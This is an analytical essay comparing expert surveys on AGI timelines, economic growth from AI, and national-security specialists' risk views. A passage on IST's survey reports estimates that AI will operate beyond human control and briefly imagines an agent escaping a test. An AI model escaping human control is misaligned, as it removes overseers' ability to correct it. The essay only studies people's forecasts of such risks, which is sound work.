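In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI and again relied on a future vote. This time it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The answer is a real probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree, which might happen some years after AGI arrives.

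The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

An AI that did every computer-based job as well as a competent professional would fail this test, because it would not beat the best tenth of accountants or lawyers. But a system that passed the test might still be unable to lay a brick. (A footnote to the institute's results describes the event differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, with no limit on cost. The fuller definition is presumably the one panelists used.)

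The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the medians gives an overall probability of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability passes 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date.

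LEAP's date is later than that of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, whose combined forecast for HLMI was 2042. This is surprising, because HLMI seems harder to achieve in most respects, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But LEAP sets a higher standard of performance, and its panelists may have allowed time for the system to reach the market and for their colleagues to accept it. AI Impacts also combines answers by averaging probability curves, while LEAP takes the median. The eight-year difference is therefore weak evidence that the two groups disagree about AI.

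LEAP's experts expect AI to complete long software tasks well before it reaches AGI. In the same wave, the institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate on the tests run by the research group METR. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' date for AGI is twenty years after their date for the eight-hour tasks, so they seem to think that success at software will carry over only slowly to the rest of office work, or that the last few occupations will take AI a long time to master.

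### How large an effect the panel expects by 2040

AGI is a capability, and its arrival would not by itself settle whether AI has transformed society. LEAP asks about that with the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Like the scale for earthquakes, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level stands for a much larger effect than the one below. Panelists divide 100% among the levels that AI's net impact on society might have reached by the end of 2040. The average answers in Wave 8 were:

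| Level | Comparison | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Technology of the epoch, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade, such as credit cards, or less | 30% | 34.5% |

The experts give the highest probability to AI mattering about as much as electricity, as the gradual view predicts. But they give levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%. LEAP's examples of a level 9 technology include agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, the two comparisons used to define transformative AI. So the average expert gives transformative AI roughly a one in three chance by 2040.

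The match isn't exact. Level 9 also includes the printing press, which many people would rank below the industrial revolution, and 2040 is somewhat further away than the "roughly a decade" of the transformative view. Level 8 by 2040 is also a faster change than the gradual view usually allows. Electricity took decades to have its full effect, so if AI had an equal effect by 2040, less than twenty years after ChatGPT's release, it would have spread more quickly.

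The 35% is also higher than the panel's roughly 20% probability of AGI by about the same date. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with medians. But it is also consistent to think that large effects from AI are more likely than AGI. A system that fails LEAP's definition of AGI because it can't do some office jobs could still transform science or warfare.

The experts expect more from AI than they did in the first wave, when the institute asked the same question, mainly because they are less confident that it will turn out to be a minor technology. In 2025 they gave 32% to levels 9 and 10 together, 31% to level 8 and 37% to everything lower. By 2026 the figure for the lower levels had fallen by seven points, while level 8 had gained four and levels 9 and 10 together had gained three.

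Some people left the panel between the two waves, so the fairest comparison uses the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The largest group of superforecasters thought a technology of the decade most likely in the first wave, but a technology of the century nine months later. Among these experts, the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

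Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages, in both directions. About 15% of the repeat participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. So in nine months, about a quarter moved by more than the distance between credit cards and electricity, which suggests that many panelists' views about 2040 are not very firm.

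## What economists forecast for growth and jobs

LEAP's experts gave AI roughly a one in three chance of mattering as much as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution by 2040. An effect that large would probably show up in economic growth. But economists who forecast growth expect it to rise only modestly, even when they assume that AI surpasses people at most kinds of work.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

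The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic partners, calls the 69 respondents "leading economists" in its summary. That description is generous, because only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers had invited, and 63% had never published in a top-five economics journal. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those who didn't, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent, which changed the results little.

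The survey used LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. A capability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. The median forecast for the rapid scenario was 15% among AI experts and 10% among economists.

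### Growth, work and wealth in 2050

Respondents forecast each economic outcome at least twice, once taking everything into account and again assuming that a particular scenario had come true. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Labor-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

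| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth per year, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Middle half of answers, if rapid | 3.0–4.5% | 3.1–10.0% | 2.6–5.0% | 3.1–7.0% |
| Productivity growth per year, overall | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Productivity growth per year, if rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
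| Labor-force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labor-force participation, if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Middle half of answers, if rapid | 50–60% | 44–61% | 36–60% | 50–63% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, overall | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, if rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists expect US growth to stay close to its recent rate, which was about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Even with rapid AI progress, they expect growth below the 4% average of 1951 to 1973. For comparison, labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of the wealth in 2023.

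The economists' overall forecast is still higher than most government and private ones. Eight of nine such forecasts for the late 2020s put growth at 1.9% to 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s give 1.3% and 1.6%. This suggests the economists expect some boost from AI, though they may also be more optimistic for other reasons.

AI experts' forecasts vary widely around the median. A quarter of them expect growth of 10% or more in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, while another quarter expect 3.1% or less. Economists' forecasts are closer together, but each economist is unsure. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives a 10% chance that growth in 2050 will be below 1% and a 10% chance that it will exceed 7%.

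The economists expect a larger change in jobs. If AI progress is rapid, they expect labor force participation to fall seven points from its level in early 2026, partly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's part by comparing participation in the slow scenario, where it falls to 59.2%, with the rapid one, where it falls to 55%. Among 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference means about 11 million fewer people in the labor force, which the researchers round down to 10 million. They warn that AI might not cause the whole difference, because a world with rapid AI progress would differ in other ways too.

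Unemployment would rise much less, from 5% to 6% in the economists' median forecast for 2050. The two forecasts are consistent because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. When the researchers pool all the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario, they find about a one in seven chance of a more extreme outcome, with participation below 45%.

### Support for policies

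Respondents also judged six policies, four of which would pay, retrain or employ workers directly. The table shows the share of each group that supports them.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 35% | 39% | 48% |
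| A guaranteed federal job | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

The public is four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups' forecasts are similar. Their disagreement therefore seems to come more from views about government and fairness than from expectations about AI. Economists thought the guarantee would raise labor force participation more than any other policy, but they still opposed it. They expected a basic income to lower participation by about two percentage points in 2030.

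None of the six policies had a median effect on growth of more than 0.3 percentage points. The largest effect came from a federal program that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

The conditional forecasts help show whether people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI does to an economy. Tom Cunningham, who reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in 2025, concluded that most of the disagreement was about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues conclude that the people they surveyed disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects.

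Their method extends the variance calculation that LEAP uses. Each respondent gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth overall and for growth after rapid progress, as well as a probability of rapid progress. From these, the researchers work out what that person must expect if progress is not rapid, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one. They then divide the total variance of the group's forecasts into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth, the results are:

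| Source of variation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The researchers calculate the bottom row by, in effect, giving every economist the group's average growth forecast for each scenario and letting only the probabilities they assign to the scenarios differ. Disagreement about growth within a scenario is around fifty times as large as the disagreement that remains. The other groups show the same pattern. Among AI experts, the figures for growth in 2050 are 31.1% and 0.4%.

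LEAP's economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, which provides a rough check on the Chicago Fed paper's results. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, twice that of the economists in the paper, but their median forecast for growth in 2030 was the same, at 2.5%.

But the result depends heavily on how little growth these economists expect capable AI to add. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, an economist who gives it a 20% chance should expect only 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 7%. If both thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference in probability would make their forecasts differ by more than three points.

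An invented example in the paper's appendix shows this effect. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of around 2%. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for only 3%. Cunningham could therefore be right about a group that includes many believers in explosive growth. The Chicago Fed sample probably has few of them, and the researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so an answer of 30% counted as 10%.

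The 16.1% also reflects more than disagreement about AI's economic effects. About two-thirds of it concerns growth if AI progress is slow or moderate, where economists may differ over immigration, trade or aging as much as over AI. The remaining third concerns growth after rapid progress and is still far larger than 0.3%.

The method may also count some disagreements about AI as disagreements about economics. Two people who both assume rapid progress may picture different technology, for example if one doubts that the robots will arrive on time. The researchers think this effect is small, because respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming better software and slower progress in robotics.

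### How far 5% growth is from explosive growth

LEAP asked about growth again in its tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026. This time the question covered all advanced economies, which have grown about 2% a year over the past two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow 5% in 2050 and gives a one in ten chance that growth that year will be at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

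An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% annual growth and in about seven at 10%. Over a decade, 5% growth makes an economy 1.6 times as large, while 30% growth, the threshold for explosive growth, makes it almost 14 times as large. So the experts' central forecast would be a remarkable change for rich countries but far below explosive growth. Even their one in ten case starts at 10%, a third of the threshold.

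The threshold applies to the whole world economy, so growth in emerging and developing economies matters too. The median expert expects it to be close to 6% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one in ten chance of at least 11%. Some panelists argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

All these forecasts assume rapid progress by 2030. In February, the median LEAP expert gave that a 20% probability. If that is right, the 10% chance that advanced economies grow at least 10% in 2050 under rapid progress adds only about 2 percentage points (0.2 × 10%) to the overall chance of such growth. Growth could also reach that rate after slower progress, so the overall chance is somewhat higher.

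In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most work by 2030. Slow adoption can easily explain why economists expect only 3.3% growth that year. It is a weaker explanation for 3.5% growth in 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to put the AI to use, unless something else also holds the economy back.

### The case for explosive growth

In ordinary growth models, the supply of labor limits how much an economy gains from new machines. A factory with ten workers and a hundred lathes gets little from another lathe. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears, because machines can run and build other machines. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

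g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output that society invests, A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose society invests 25% of output, a dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of machines wear out. Then g = 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5%. If a dollar of machines produced $1.40 instead, g would be 30%. As long as A stays constant, output grows at the same rate as the machines.

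More machines therefore aren't enough unless A also rises a lot. Automating research could raise A that much. More output pays for more computers, which do more research, which raises A and increases output again. Today the number of human researchers limits this loop. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which automating research leads to a "singularity", meaning explosive growth.

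Karger and colleagues contrast two estimates of AI's effect on growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments about explosive growth, give it about a 50% chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu considered near-term adoption of AI, while Erdil and Besiroglu assumed machines that could do almost any job.

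Critics reply that research has slow steps of its own. An AI might design a thousand promising drugs in a day, but patients would still have to take them for months before anyone knew whether they worked. Aghion and colleagues also take this objection seriously. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they hold that AI could in principle cause a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth within bounds.

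### Why free work might only double output

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, every product needs equal amounts of office work and physical work. Fifty people do each kind, and together they make 100 products a day. If AI starts doing all the office work at no cost and the fifty office workers move to physical work, the economy makes 200 products a day. Output only doubles, even though half of all tasks have become free. If the office workers couldn't retrain, output would not rise at all.

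In this economy, if AI does a share a of the tasks for free and everyone moves to the rest, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

The factor is 2 when half of the tasks are automated, 10 when 90% are and 100 when 99% are, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

The example assumes that extra office work cannot make up for a lack of physical work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and it is 0 in the example. For values below 1, making half of the tasks free raises output by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)), which gives 2 when σ is 0 and 4 when σ is 0.5. As σ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. Economists who expect the same AI can therefore forecast very different growth if they disagree about σ.

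In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a full model of the US economy around such bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They assume that σ is below 1 and that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labor costs. They estimate from historical data that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from workers to machines, which improve faster. But people still do the remaining tasks and improve at them slowly, so those tasks increasingly hold back total output.

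According to a summary of their talk at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, automation accounts for about half of past growth. The summary also gives their main conclusion about the future, that AI may produce explosive growth but weak links would delay it by about 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a scenario, from an early version of the paper, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040.

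Other assumptions lead to much faster growth in the same model. In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticizes the paper. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Running the model can't settle this disagreement, which is largely about the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti also call their numbers preliminary.

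The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks can shrink. In the example above, output grows 30% a year if the share of tasks that still need people shrinks by about 23% a year. If that share started at half of all tasks, it would be less than 4% after ten years. That is extremely fast, but people who hold the transformative view expect this kind of change.

Bottlenecks may even speed up their own removal, because once office work is free, anyone who can automate physical work stands to gain the entire remaining wage bill. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a related process, in which machines learn from the data they gather while working. In this model, when tasks can't easily replace one another, investment flows to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks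 if automation advances fast enough.

This reply fails if some essential task can never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, as the economist Pascual Restrepo defines the term. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the economy does unlimited amounts of that task or the value of doing a little more of it becomes unlimited. If machines can't do one of these physical tasks at any price, people keep working however much computing power the economy has. But this is an assumption about robots, and the rapid scenario in the Chicago Fed survey makes the opposite one, that robots can help in any home or factory.

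### Why capable AI might spread slowly

People may keep doing tasks for years after AI can do them well. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists the costs of checking AI's work, controlling its quality, dealing with legal liability and fitting it into existing systems. A hospital might have software that reads scans better than its radiologists and still need years to settle who is responsible for a missed tumor. Delays in adoption were the most common reason economists in the Chicago Fed survey gave for expecting modest growth. They often pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity.

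Defenders of explosive growth can answer that AI might do much of this work itself. Installing electric motors meant rebuilding factories, whereas a capable AI could rewrite a firm's software, train its staff and check its own output against a second system. New firms could also start with AI and take customers from those that adapt slowly. These arguments are weakest where the law requires a human, such as for signing prescriptions, because better AI doesn't remove that requirement.

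Slow adoption would delay automated research less than other uses of AI, since a few AI companies could use it without waiting for hospitals or banks. AI could therefore help build better AI for years before economic growth rose much. But for GDP to grow by 30% a year, businesses outside the laboratory would still have to adopt the resulting inventions, and someone would have to build the factories, power stations and robots that use them.

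## What policy and national-security specialists forecast

Economists and AI researchers have answered several large surveys about AI, but forecasts from people who work in national security are scarce. A Forecasting Research Institute researcher says in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had found this group very difficult to reach. In 2026 an American think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems by 2032.

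If these respondents are outsiders, the result contradicts the idea that only AI companies and the safety community hold short timelines.

### Who answered, and what they forecast

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, and paid $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government, half of them for ten years or more. They included former under secretaries, senior directors from the National Security Council and retired generals.

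Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define AGI-like systems as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains" and superintelligent systems as those "significantly surpassing humans in all domains". Their AGI definition doesn't mention cost or public release, or specify which humans the system has to match. They also paraphrase their questions instead of printing the questionnaire, so readers can't check the exact wording.

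Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI. The median year for a 50% chance was 2032. About 63% gave 2032 or earlier, and 80% gave 2035 or earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's online summary, also called *AI and the Future of National Security*, gives 2040 as the median year for a 90% chance, so the forecasts are confident as well as early.

The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, and respondents typically expected it five years after AGI. Twenty respondents said superintelligence would never follow AGI.

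Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a later date for a 50% chance than for a 90% chance. IST kept their middle answers. Leaving them out would not overturn the main result, because even if all seventeen had said 2032 or earlier, the 63% would only fall to about 56%.

### Losing control of AI

IST also asked how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but a quarter of respondents said 15% or less and another quarter said 75% or more. About 87% gave at least a 10% chance, the finding in the headline of DiMolfetta's news report *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (2026).

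That headline is more accurate than some of IST's own publicity. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would escape human control was 33%, but IST's online summary reports that 33% of respondents expected it to happen. According to Mauro, one of the survey's authors said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although at least half of them put the chance at about one in three or less.

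The answers may be so far apart because respondents pictured different events. IST's summary describes AI operating beyond control "with no way to regain it", but the full report's description of the question doesn't include that condition. The same person could reasonably answer 75% if they imagined an AI agent escaping from a test for a weekend and 15% if they imagined a permanent takeover.

Respondents thought a catastrophe, which IST defined as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050, was much less likely. Only 26% gave it at least a 10% chance, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1%. The typical respondent therefore seems to think humans could lose control of AI without millions of people dying.

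### How many think the risk is already too high

The survey's best-known finding is that 61% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at or above the level they thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) found this by comparing respondents' answers to two questions, one about the likely risk and one about the acceptable risk. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST's press release, attributes this view to "a majority of national security experts".

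However, only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. The percentages in the report imply these counts:

| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Lower | 22 | 39% | 20% |

Thirty-four people put the risk at or above their limit, about 31% of the whole sample. Nobody knows how the other 55 would have answered. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit, and those who did name one may differ from the rest in how worried they are.

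Even the 61% depends on IST including the nine people in the middle row. Respondents chose ranges, such as 1% to just under 5%, so IST counts someone who sees a 2% risk and would accept 4% as being at her limit. Without those nine people, the share falls below half.

About 35% of those who answered the question would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1%, so even a risk estimate of 1% would exceed their limit. The result probably reflects these respondents' low tolerance for risk as much as their estimates of it.

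### Whether the respondents are outsiders

Most of these specialists work for employers outside the safety community, but their work makes them look much less like outsiders. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85% analyze AI's risks and opportunities, or develop strategies for them, as part of their job. More than half named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise.

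IST also partnered on the project with the Future of Life Institute, which describes its work as reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The authors take sole responsibility for the analysis, and there is no sign that the partner changed any results. Its involvement could still have affected which questions IST asked and who agreed to take part, since officials who consider loss of control to be science fiction have little reason to spend forty minutes answering questions about it.

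Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. The report's foreword nevertheless presents the sample size as a protection against bias, but inviting more people from the same networks would mostly add more people with the same interests.

In their written answers, the respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national-security community underestimates how fast AI is progressing. If they are right, they aren't typical, because their colleagues expect slower progress than they do. Jim Mitre, who directs work on emerging risks at RAND, likewise said in its *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that many people in national security "aren't up to speed" on where AI might be going.

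It is also unclear how independently the respondents reached their dates. People who work on AI policy are likely to have read professional forecasts, and some may have adopted them. That could explain why, as IST notes, the respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, a group known for its short timelines. IST instead takes the similarity as a sign that different communities see the same leap in capability.

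In the survey, about 70 experienced officials outside the AI companies gave short timelines, with dates of 2032 or earlier, but their answers can't establish how common that view is in their profession.

### Foreign-policy specialists who weren't chosen for their interest in AI

A survey about world affairs in general avoids some of this self-selection. In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from its network, who were citizens of 72 countries. AI was one of many topics, along with NATO, nuclear weapons and climate change. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), 58% of respondents expect AGI by 2036, which the survey defined as an AI system that equals or surpasses human "cognitive abilities" in "any task".

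This survey is better evidence than IST's that short timelines have spread beyond AI specialists. But its respondents also expected many other dramatic events. Seventy percent thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and more than 40% expected another world war. Fifty-eight percent expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, which two of the Atlantic Council's own economics specialists called "very likely wrong". Respondents who expect this much upheaval may also overestimate the chance of AGI.

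Expecting AGI also doesn't commit these strategists to the transformative view. Only 14% named job losses and economic disruption from technologies such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity over the next decade, up from 6% a year earlier, while 30% named war between major powers. When IST asked its respondents how AI would reshape conflict, their own field, the most common answer was that they didn't know (32%), and 15% expected no significant change.

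In the Atlantic Council's survey, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next ten years, and 32% did not. The Atlantic Council calls this outlook much more optimistic than the American public's, citing the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of AI experts and US adults. This gap in optimism between experts and the public doesn't show which group expects AGI sooner, because someone may dread AGI they expect in five years, or be optimistic because they expect only useful office software.

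The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports forecasts of who will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, but no date for AGI. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build it, while 54% expected dozens. Few gave answers in between. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether larger models will keep getting better, a trend that would keep the best systems expensive and limited to a few actors. Forecasts of AGI depend partly on the same technical question.

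### What comparisons between professions can show

Definitions can make one group look far more alarmed than another. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 kinds of harm. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the specialists judged 18 of these harms more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further action. In IST's survey, only about a quarter of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance by 2050.

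But GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the MIT study counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. IST's definition required 10 million deaths, so the two groups could give these different answers even if they agreed completely about AI.

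Forecasts of AGI raise the same problem:

| Group | When they answered | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST's security specialists | April to July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median of 2032 |
| Atlantic Council's strategists | November to December 2025 | AI that matches people's cognitive abilities across any task | 58% expect it by 2036 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2042 |
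| LEAP's experts | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees that an affordable commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals at most non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

Question wording alone could explain why the security specialists' AGI date in this table is eighteen years earlier than that of LEAP's mixed panel. It produced a larger gap between AI Impacts' dates for HLMI and full automation of labor.

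If one group gave an earlier date than another despite facing a clearly harder definition, it would probably expect faster progress. But IST's definition isn't clearly harder or easier than LEAP's. It covers "all domains", which might include physical work, but it doesn't require a commercial product, a limit on cost or a future vote by the panel.

IST and the Atlantic Council asked the most similar questions, both about human-level ability across all domains or tasks. Eighty percent of IST's respondents expect this by 2035, compared with 58% of the Atlantic Council's by 2036. Since both groups work on security and foreign policy, familiarity with AI may explain more of the difference than profession does. But the Atlantic Council's respondents also answered about six months earlier, and about half of them weren't American.

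Comparisons within one survey avoid most of these problems, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time. LEAP compared its policy specialists with its other experts this way and found few differences. Staff from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, helped write IST's report, so a future IST survey could give half of its respondents LEAP's definition of AGI. If that half's median were in the late 2040s instead of 2032, the wording would explain most of the gap.

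## How far lab leaders and safety researchers differ from the rest, and why

Safety researchers typically expect AGI in the early 2030s. IST's security specialists expect it at about the same time, but LEAP's experts expect it much later, so the forecasts don't divide neatly between the safety community and everyone else.

### The dates side by side

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people who planned to attend. Fifty-nine of them let the organizers publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing each one better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent thought there was a 25% chance that AGI would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance that it would by 2033.

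The AI Futures Project concentrates on an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which an AI company has when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were slightly earlier again. Halstead puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%.

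The group expects a later date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Lifland's median forecast for such AI was early 2035 as of January 2026, before he moved his coding forecast forward.

The heads of the AI companies make public statements instead of answering surveys. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and three thousand days from then is late 2032. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In October 2025 Altman also announced March 2028 as a target, rather than a forecast, for an automated AI researcher.

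| Group | When | Sample | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | 1 | Superintelligence | Possibly within "a few thousand days" |
| Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | 1 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | 1 | Something one could reasonably call AGI | Maybe in 5 to 10 years |
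| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | 1 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | AI that could do over 90% of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply | Median of 2033 |
| IST's security specialists | April to July 2026 | 111 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median of 2032 |
| Atlantic Council's strategists | November to December 2025 | 447 | AI that matches people's cognitive abilities in any task | 58% expect it by 2036 |
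| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | 50% chance by 2042 |
| LEAP's experts | April to May 2026 | Panel of 339 in 2025 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if by 2100 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Panel of 60 in 2025 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2047, if by 2100 |
| Economists in the Chicago Fed paper | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 | AI surpasses people at most work by 2030 | Median probability of 10% |

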